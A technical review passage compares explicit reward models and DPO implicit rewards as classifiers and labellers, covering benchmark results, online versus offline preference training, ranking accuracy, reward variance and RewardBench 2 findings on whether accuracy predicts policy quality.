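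The DPO models' lead may also be due to subject matter. Three of the four training datasets consist of conversations with chatbots, while the RM-Bench average depends heavily on math, code and safety. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards trained on a small chat dataset did better than explicit ones on math and code. If the same is true here, the DPO models' lead should be concentrated in math and code. All the models in the table were also weak classifiers, with accuracies of at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

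### RMGAP and Reward Auditor

*RMGAP*, published in May 2026, tests whether a reward model can recognize which style suits a prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each response. In one case, all four responses define armed robbery. A terse, formal definition suits a prompt about preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits one about a safety workshop for teenagers. The researchers checked the math and code responses for correctness, so the right choice among them depends on style.

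The benchmark reports accuracy on pairs and on choosing the best of all four responses, for which guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Type | Pair accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

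The best explicit model was 14.6 points more accurate on pairs than the better DPO model. The two Tulu 3 models are more comparable because they share a base model, and they differed by half as much, 7.3 points. The other half is the difference between the best explicit model and the explicit Tulu 3 model. RM-Mistral-7B outscored every DPO model on RewardBench but did no better than guessing on these pairs.

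Reward Auditor (Zang et al.) altered the prompts or responses in RM-Bench pairs, for example by adding typing errors to a prompt or translating a response, and tested whether 26 models became less confident in the preferred response. This isn't a measure of accuracy, because a model can lose confidence without changing its choice. The chat results include only two DPO models, and their results differ too much to support a conclusion about DPO models in general. Tulu 2 DPO 13B showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten types of alteration. SOLAR lost confidence under all five types of change to the responses, by an average of 0.9 standard deviations when responses were rewritten in a detailed Markdown format.

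### Why the rankings disagree

The benchmarks require different behavior. A classifier does well on RM-Bench if it ignores style and notices errors, but on RMGAP a classifier that ignored style would have little basis for choosing between responses. Lambert and colleagues designed the main RewardBench sections so that the preferred response is usually about as long as the rejected one or shorter, which penalizes models that favor long answers. The older datasets in Prior Sets don't control for length.

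Small differences in training data can also have large effects. According to Lambert and colleagues, the DPO models Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback. On RewardBench's Safety section, alpha scored 74.3% and beta scored 61.0%. This 13-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between DPO models and explicit reward models.

The base models differ in quality and age. In the 2024 RewardBench results, the three highest-scoring classifiers all used Llama 3, while the Tulu 2 DPO models used the older Llama 2. The age gap was wider in RMGAP, where the best explicit models date from 2025, while the Tulu 3 and Zephyr DPO models date from 2024 and 2023. Explicit models had also improved without a new base model. Skywork's first reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on RMGAP pairs, and its second, on the same base, scored 68.0%.

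Developers also train the two kinds of model for different purposes. An explicit reward model only scores responses, so its developers can choose data and settings that improve classification, with public benchmarks as a target. Developers of DPO models mainly want good generated text, and the best settings for that may not be the best for classification. Lambert and colleagues note that developers commonly train explicit reward models for one pass over the data and DPO models for more than one.

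Among released models, the scores favor a recent explicit reward model for labeling responses in online DPO, but they are much weaker evidence that its explicit form makes it accurate. Comparisons within the Tulu family remove some of the other differences between models, but their results conflict. The DPO models scored higher than the explicit model on RM-Bench but lower on RMGAP.

The rankings also don't show which model would train a better policy. Lambert and colleagues left that question open, and RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, included training experiments to address it. Liu and colleagues compared four explicit Tulu 2.5 reward models with the policies that PPO trained on them. The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and the policies' performance on math, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Neither correlation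 is significant at the 5% level, and the tasks didn't measure win rate.

Zang and colleagues measured win rates for policies trained with ten reward models. For each reward model, they trained one policy on ordinary chat data and another on altered data, then had GPT-5 compare the two policies' responses. When a reward model lost more confidence in the audit, the policy trained on altered data tended to have a lower win rate, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But both policies in each comparison used the same reward model, so the win rates measure how well training withstood the alterations. A reward model with a high win rate could still produce a worse policy than one with a lower win rate.

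## Accuracy and win rate measured in the same training runs

Testing the second claim, that the gap in accuracy accounts for the gap in win rates, requires measuring accuracy and win rate for the same policies. In a May 2024 paper, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both during online and offline training. Two other 2024 papers, one by Chen and colleagues and the other titled *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured both during offline training.

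### A simulation with a golden judge

Tang and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' simulation, in which a large model stands in for human judges. They followed the same procedure for each of four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

1. Train a golden preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels.
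2. Relabel all the training pairs with the golden model. From then on, its choices count as the truth.
3. Train a proxy preference model with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs.
4. Start a policy of the same size from a supervised model that has learned to produce both the preferred and the rejected responses.
5. Train one copy of the policy offline, using the IPO loss on the relabelled pairs. Train another copy online, using the same loss on pairs that the policy generates and the proxy labels.

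Each online run lasted 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, so the proxy labelled 128,000 fresh pairs. Win rates came from the golden model's comparisons of each policy's responses with those of a baseline policy on 2,048 prompts. The baseline had been trained online with the golden model as the labeller. A policy that matched the baseline would have a win rate of 50%.

Tang and colleagues trained the online policies with one fixed group of settings. For the offline policies, they tried three learning rates, three values of β, and runs of 4,000 and 20,000 steps. The online policies still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though the extra tuning should have helped the offline policies. The gap in peak win rate was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. All the prompts came from the training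 data, so the results don't show how either method handles new prompts.

### How accurately each model classified pairs

The proxies classified about 70% to 90% of the stored training pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Tang and colleagues conclude that a proxy is generally a more accurate classifier than a policy of the same size, which is consistent with the first claim.

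However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's form. The proxy took both responses as input together, while a policy scores each one separately. The proxy also had a different loss and a learning rate ten times the policies' default, and it trained until its accuracy on a validation set stopped improving. Both accuracy figures describe pairs that the models had trained on, so the proxy may have fitted its training data more closely. Lin and colleagues, who used held-out pairs and reward models that score one response at a time, found no consistent accuracy gap on in-distribution data.

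The online policies were much worse than the offline policies at classifying the stored pairs. Their accuracy stayed at or slightly below 50% throughout training, even as their win rates rose above those of the offline policies. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that an online policy's response distribution shifts whenever it makes progress on one batch of pairs, so it never has a fixed set of pairs to learn. Offline policies also have an advantage in this comparison because they train on the golden labels of these pairs, and online policies do not.

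Accuracy on fresh pairs is more relevant to online training, since those are the pairs that the proxy has to label. Tang and colleagues took pairs from ten evenly spaced points in an online run and had the golden model label them. The proxy was generally much more accurate on these pairs than both the offline and the online policy, even though the online policy had trained on this stream of pairs. The proxy's accuracy fell during the run because the policy's responses drifted away from the stored responses that the proxy had learned from. Tang and colleagues suggest that this decline partly explains why online training eventually over-optimizes.

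They also tested whether policies could classify their own samples. The ideal IPO policy would classify them perfectly under Bradley-Terry preferences, but none of the trained policies, online or offline, did significantly better than guessing. Tang and colleagues infer that all of them were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

These measurements are imprecise. Each curve comes from a single training run. Accuracy on the stored pairs is measured on samples of 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so an online policy's accuracy of 48% is within sampling error of guessing. Each measurement on the fresh pairs uses only 64 pairs, with a standard error of about 6 points, so a difference of 10 points between two of them could easily be due to chance. The large gap between the proxies and the policies is more certain than the exact shape of the decline.

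### Accuracy and win rate in offline training

Tang and colleagues plotted the classification accuracy of offline policies against their win rates and found little correlation, though the two should rise together if accuracy drives performance. They conclude that training a policy to classify the stored pairs better, for instance by changing the loss or the architecture, is unlikely to raise its win rate much.

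The plot alone is weak evidence for this conclusion. Offline accuracy soon reaches 60% to 70% and then stays in that narrow range. If the true accuracies were spread evenly over the range, their standard deviation would be 2.9 points, about the same as the sampling error from 256 pairs. If each measurement used a new sample, a perfect correlation would then appear as only about 0.7, and a weaker but real relationship could easily go undetected.

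*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a broader test. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βΔ), which is zero once a pair's margin βΔ reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against the human-written ones in the dataset.

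For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classified more accurately and wrote better summaries. Among IPO policies of the same size, accuracy and win rate had no visible relationship. The training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

The same experiments suggest one way for a policy to improve as a classifier without writing better text. In many preference datasets, people chose the longer response more often than the shorter one, so a policy can classify many pairs correctly by learning to reward length. Length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward of a policy's own samples in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more when a tight KL budget limited how much the policy could change. Correcting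 for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimization.

These results are stronger evidence than those of Tang and colleagues because they cover three losses, three model sizes and many settings. Both studies measure accuracy only for offline policies and use models that are small by current standards. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the measurements on current models.

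### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which leaves out the reference policy. Most of the released preference-trained models that they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. To judge whether this was low, they calculated the accuracy that a policy would have if it optimized its objective perfectly. Let α be the share of judges who prefer the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both DPO and RLHF then have the same ideal policy π*, which satisfies

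π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

The ideal policy ranks the pair correctly if this ratio is greater than 1. In the earlier example, the reference policy favors the rejected response by 5 in log-probability. The ideal policy corrects that ranking if more than 62% of judges prefer the better response when β = 0.1, but only if more than 99.3% do when β = 1.

The calculation requires votes from several judges on each pair. Chen and colleagues used the Alpaca Farm validation set, which has four votes per pair, and tried values of β from 0.01 to 10. The table shows the median of the resulting ideal accuracies.

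| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Length-normalized ranking accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 points, but they probably overstate how far training fell short. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.999 when all four judges agreed, but four matching votes don't show that nearly everyone would agree. They also compared each model with the ideal policy for the Alpaca Farm pairs, which may not resemble the pairs used to train that model.

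Preference training had little effect on these scores. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 46.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.5% after DPO. Tulu 2's accuracy was 46.7% before DPO and 46.1% after.

### How much DPO must lower the loss to correct a ranking

Chen and colleagues found a similar result in controlled training runs. They ran DPO three times each on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with the HH-RLHF data, and tracked how the models ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings. It had lowered the training loss mostly by widening the margins of pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

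The reason lies in the loss. Let c be the reference policy's preference for the rejected response, log[π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]. The DPO loss on the pair is

−log σ(β · {log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] + c})

The policy ranks the pair correctly if the logarithm inside the braces is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). For the pair worked through earlier, c is 5 and β is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.474. The pair's loss was 0.554, still above that threshold.

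If the reference policy had instead favored the preferred response by 5, c would be −5 and the threshold would be 0.974. The policy could then get worse on this pair, with the loss rising from 0.693 to 0.9, and still rank the pair correctly. Ranking accuracy after DPO can therefore reflect preferences that the reference policy already had.

Some pairs are practically impossible to correct. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user has decided to check a VPN service on a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference policy favors the short reply by 457.6 in log-probability. With β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the policy to rank the pair correctly. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, so DPO had moved the policy in the wrong direction on this pair.

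Examples like this one make low ranking accuracy less worrying than it sounds. A policy could word the same advice in countless ways, so any particular long paragraph is extremely improbable. A good policy might usually answer this user with advice and still give "You're welcome." a higher probability than that exact paragraph. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones and had less clear-cut labels, a problem more training wouldn't fix.

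### Close to the reference policy and far from it

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate on checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during a pass of DPO training. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared 500 of the policy's responses with the reference policy's. Accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising and win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still decreasing, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense.

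In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the reference policy's influence by multiplying c in the DPO loss by a factor γ, from 0 to 2. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. At γ = 0, the reference policy drops out of the loss, and any pair with a loss below 0.693 is ranked correctly. At γ = 2, the pair worked through earlier would need a loss below 0.313, instead of 0.474, to be ranked correctly. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when γ was at least 1.25, but did not do so reliably at lower values.

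A short calculation shows why the two should agree at the start of training. Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the current policy π, and that a training step raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Let W be the probability that the updated policy's response beats a response from a frozen copy of π. Averaged over pairs,

E[∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)] = 4∇W

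The left side is the direction that widens the margins on the pairs, and the right side is the direction that raises the win rate. The two directions are the same for pairs that the policy has just generated.

At the start of offline training, the policy is identical to the reference policy. If the stored pairs came from the reference policy, the first steps of DPO or IPO improve both classification accuracy and win rate. As the policy changes, the stored pairs no longer represent what it generates, and some training steps may then improve classification of those pairs while making the policy's output worse.

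This also reconciles the results of Chen and colleagues with those of Tang and colleagues. Suppose five checkpoints have accuracies of 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and win rates of 20%, 30%, 34%, 30% and 20%. The correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.97 for the first three checkpoints but zero for all five. A study that covers a whole training run, including over-optimization, can therefore find no correlation even if accuracy and win rate rise together at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, policies with loose KL limits often reached their highest win rates after a quarter of the data, so most of their checkpoints came after the peak.

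The studies differ in other ways that could matter. The other two studies used the implicit reward, while Chen and colleagues used ranking accuracy. They also measured distance by the change in the network's weights, which has no simple relation to KL divergence. With 500 comparisons, each of their win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, so small changes mean little.

A policy's accuracy in classifying stored preference pairs is therefore a poor guide to when developers should stop training. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among DPO checkpoints by measuring win rate directly.

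### Why preferred responses become less likely

As in the earlier example, preferred responses became less likely when real policies were trained. Tang and colleagues tracked the average of log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] over the stored pairs, where y_w is the preferred response. This average fell in all their experiments, most of all in offline training. The offline policies became better classifiers by making the preferred responses less likely and reducing the likelihood of the rejected ones even more. Tang and colleagues add that the size of the fall depends on the dataset and that other researchers have seen milder falls.

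The decline is partly a matter of arithmetic. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these resemble samples from it. For samples from the reference policy,

E[log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This can't be positive, and it becomes more negative as the policy moves away. The supervised model of Tang and colleagues was trained on both responses in each pair, so the formula applies to the average over preferred and rejected responses. If that average is −5 and the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 3 on average, the mean log-ratio is −3.5 for preferred responses and −6.5 for rejected ones. With the same average of −5, the preferred responses could become more likely only if the difference were more than 10.

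A fall in likelihood isn't necessarily harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares win rate with the decline in the preferred responses' implicit reward on held-out pairs. As the decline grew, win rate first rose and then fell, much as it did with KL divergence, so only too large a decline went along with over-optimization.

Lowering the probability of the stored responses can help or hurt, depending on which responses gain that probability. The same researchers studied this in a small artificial task. A policy chose one of three actions at each step, and the sequence of actions stood in for a text. The dataset contained one preference between two sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods lowered the probability of both stored sequences and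 gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the dataset.

*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern for DPO on reasoning problems, where the margin between preferred and rejected responses grew while the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell. The paper's alternative method trains on estimates of the value of a response or reasoning step instead of on preferences. With this method, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose steadily, and the resulting policies outperformed DPO's. Because the method also changes the training signal, the comparison doesn't show that the rise in implicit reward caused the improvement.

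### The policy's accuracy and the labeller's

The lack of correlation between accuracy and win rate doesn't settle the second claim, because the plot by Tang and colleagues shows the accuracy of the trained policy rather than that of the proxy. In online training, the proxy labels the fresh responses, so its accuracy might affect what the policy learns. An offline policy's implicit reward doesn't label any responses for training, so its accuracy could be irrelevant to win rate even if a more accurate labeller would greatly improve an online policy.

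Their version of the hypothesis includes the claim that offline policies would improve if they classified better, and the plot is evidence against that claim. It provides no evidence about how the proxy's accuracy would affect an online policy.

The online IPO loss shows where the labeller's accuracy enters. For pairs that the policy has just generated, the average gradient of the loss is

(4/β) · ∇[β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − W]

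where W is again the probability of beating a frozen copy of the policy, this time as judged by the labeller. Each step therefore raises the win rate that the labeller perceives, minus the usual KL penalty. The policy's accuracy on stored pairs doesn't appear in this expression. This is why an online policy can keep improving while it classifies those pairs no better than a coin toss.

The effect of labelling errors depends on their pattern. Suppose the labeller is right with probability a on every pair and its errors are random. The errors partly cancel the correct labels, so the term for the true win rate is multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 0.8 at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 70%. The policy then behaves as though β were 1.25 or 2.5 times as large. It stays closer to the reference policy, but in this idealized case developers could lower β to reach the same win rate at the same KL divergence.

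Random errors alone would thus poorly explain a gap at equal KL divergence. Systematic errors, however, can push the policy in a wrong direction that no choice of β corrects. For example, a labeller that always prefers the longer of two good responses pushes the policy towards longer text at every step. Two labellers with the same accuracy can therefore train very different policies.

In the simulation, the golden model labelled every stored pair and also judged the win rates, so the offline policies learned from error-free labels. The online policies learned from the proxy, whose labels were imperfect and became less accurate during training, but they still achieved higher win rates. This result also counts against a simple version of the second claim, because more accurate labels on the training pairs can't explain the online policies' advantage.

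A narrower version of the claim could still be true. A proxy trained on correct labels might generalize to fresh responses better than an offline policy trained on the same labels, and online training might succeed by transferring what the proxy learned to the policy. The proxy did classify fresh pairs better than the offline policy, which fits this account. But that result also fits the alternative, in which online training succeeds mainly because the policy learns from its own current responses. Tang and colleagues favor an explanation based on on-policy sampling and support it with separate experiments on the data, the loss and the size of the policy.

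To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to keep the online loop fixed and change only the labeller. The simulation's baseline policy comes close to providing this comparison. It was trained online with the default settings and the golden model as its labeller, so how far an online policy falls below a 50% win rate against it reflects the harm from the proxy's errors. Tang and colleagues used the baseline only to measure win rates and did not try labellers of intermediate accuracy.

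## Experiments that change the reward model

If online training beats offline training because its reward model is accurate, a less accurate reward model should produce a worse policy. Several groups have changed the reward model in experiments, some with DPO loops and some with reinforcement learning.

### Two labellers in the same DPO loop

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test, with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, then continued with two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts. They labelled the policy's new responses with the explicit model in one version and with the DPO policy's implicit reward in the other.

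The measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4. Length control statistically adjusts the win rate to remove the advantage of longer responses.

| Labeller | Starting model | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
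| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit labeller and 1.0 with the implicit one. At face value, the choice of labeller accounts for almost three quarters of the online policy's lead over offline DPO, which supports the second claim.

The estimate is rough. It comes from one small model, and the table has no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1 point for each win rate. The online runs also used prompts and training steps that offline DPO didn't have. The two labellers differ in more than accuracy, too. The implicit reward comes from the DPO policy that the loop then trains, so the labeller and the policy are likely to share mistakes, which the labels can't correct.

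### A policy that labels its own responses

In theory, a policy should learn nothing new about human preferences from its own implicit reward. Suppose DPO has trained a policy π₁ from a reference policy π₀, and new labels follow the probabilities implied by the implicit reward β log(π₁/π₀). If the next round keeps π₀ as its reference, the best policy is π₁ again. If the next round takes π₁ as its reference and keeps the same β, the best policy is

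π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(log(π₁/π₀)) = π₁²/π₀

A round of self-labelling doubles the difference in log-ratios to π₀ between any two responses, just as halving β in the first round would have. In the earlier two-response example, the first round raised the probability of the better response from 20% to 65%, and a round of self-labelling would raise it to 93%. The second round helps if the first stopped too early and hurts if the policy had already moved far enough.

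In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless got large gains from such a loop, which they call DICE. They started with Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama 3 8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed a new pair. They could mix in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs to keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned. Each round used the previous round's policy as the new reference.

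The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More offline DPO | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Policy prompted to grade its responses | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama 3 at 18.2%. DICE added 8.0 and 9.4 points, respectively, without a separate reward model. A large gain from fresh responses therefore doesn't require an explicit classifier.

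Much of the gain came from a correction for length. Without it, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for each character, set so that winners and losers had about the same average length. They tested the correction on Zephyr with self-labelled pairs only. One round gave a win rate of 13.3% without the penalty, 18.9% with it, and 14.4% with a penalty twice as large, which cut the average response from 2,109 characters to 876. The implicit reward alone thus added less than 1 point, about as much as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, and correcting its length bias added another 5.6.

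Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared labellers on 500 pairs from the first Zephyr round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of them. An explicit reward model trained from the same base model on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. Explicit models are usually more accurate than implicit ones on new responses, but these pairs favored the implicit reward more than a random sample would have. Each pair consisted of the two responses, out of 16, with the largest gap in length-corrected implicit reward, and a classifier is usually most accurate where its margins are widest. The main experiments also included no policy trained on the explicit model's labels, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the implicit reward's labels were better for training.

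The improvement stopped after three rounds, as one would expect if self-labelling mostly pushes a policy further in a direction it has already taken.

### Reward variance

When reinforcement learning replaces the DPO loss, the size of the gaps between rewards starts to matter as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The quantity that explains this is reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

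Var = E[(r(x, y) − V)²]

Here V is the policy's average reward on the prompt. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses sampled from the policy. The variance is low when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce, even if it gives very different scores to unlikely responses.

A small example shows the effect on training. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. One reward model scores them 1, 0.9 and −1, so it orders all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, so it orders B and C incorrectly and has an accuracy of two thirds. Both use the full range from −1 to 1. The policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, and reinforcement learning follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The true average reward G then changes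 at the rate

Σ_y π(y)² · [true reward(y) − G] · [r(y) − V]

The KL penalty doesn't affect the first step, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference policy. The table gives the result for two starting policies.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Reward model | Accuracy | Reward variance | Initial rate of change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | Perfect order | 100% | 0.08 | 0.014 |
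| 49%, 49%, 2% | One wrong pair | 67% | 0.98 | 0.240 |
| 2%, 49%, 49% | Perfect order | 100% | 0.91 | 0.229 |
| 2%, 49%, 49% | One wrong pair | 67% | 0.29 | −0.119 |

Which reward model is better depends on the policy being trained. The first policy mostly produces A and B. The accurate model scores these almost equally, so the policy hardly changes, while the inaccurate model improves it about 18 times faster. The second policy mostly produces B and C, which the inaccurate model ranks in the wrong order, so training with that model makes the policy worse at first.

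Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as Var^(−1/3), where Var is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can need less training time than a perfect one, by any margin, and that which of two reward models trains faster can depend on the starting policy.

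The researchers tested the argument on Pythia-2.8B, using the ArmoRM reward model as a stand-in for true human preference. They fit five reward models to different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the starting policy. A sixth kept the exact order of the true rewards but compressed the gaps between them. They put all rewards on the same scale before training.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
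|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

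These correlations come from only six reward models, and they depend strongly on the compressed model, which was built to be accurate but to train policies slowly. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five models in the same order, so either property could explain their results. The five do show that accuracy on responses from other sources can be misleading, because the model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the text it had to score during training. According to Razin and colleagues, models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

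The benefit of high variance is also limited. With longer training, policies trained on the learned reward models stopped gaining true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward itself, and their true reward could fall. More accurate models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. Comparisons of online and offline training often hold KL divergence constant, so a faster start may have little bearing on their results.

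The argument also applies less to online DPO, where a labeller only has to pick the better of two responses. For the first policy in the example, about 92% of the pairs with two different responses would compare A with B. Both reward models order that pair correctly, so training with either would produce almost identical policies. Reward variance is therefore a stronger reason to doubt accuracy as a measure of reward models for PPO than as a measure of labellers for online DPO or IPO.

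### Can a reward model be too accurate?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a stronger result, that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by saving reward models after different amounts of training, from 2 steps to several thousand. Three other reward models evaluated the finished policies.

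| Property | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three properties and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models overfitted and gave the policy less useful feedback.

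The evidence for a true paradox is weak. The evaluators were hardly more accurate than the best reward models, so a policy could lose points because the evaluator was wrong. The results are plotted as three-dimensional surfaces, which make it hard to judge whether the peaks exceed the noise between runs. Extra training also changes the scale and spread of a reward model's scores, not just its accuracy. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, which fits the argument about reward variance, but less variable rewards for factuality.

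### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Larger studies compare many released or newly trained reward models by the policies they produce. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that, before these studies, developers commonly measured a reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset without establishing that this accuracy predicts the policy's performance.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *RewardBench 2*. On most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection. A version of Tulu 3 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven test sets, covering math, code, factual questions and general instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark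 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected.

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained offline with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but higher scores soon stopped helping. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues also found, in a 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO, that reward models with different accuracies gave similar results.

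Some reward models with high scores failed badly, under either of two conditions:

- The reward model started from a different model than the policy did. Both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but reward models built on the Instruct version often didn't help the Tulu policy at all.
- The reward model had learned from other prompts than those used in PPO. This happened when its training data came only from Skywork's preference collection and the PPO prompts came from Tulu's.

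The different starting model did more damage, and a weaker KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for PPO. They recommend following a high-scoring reward model's recipe with one's own base model and prompts rather than downloading the model itself.

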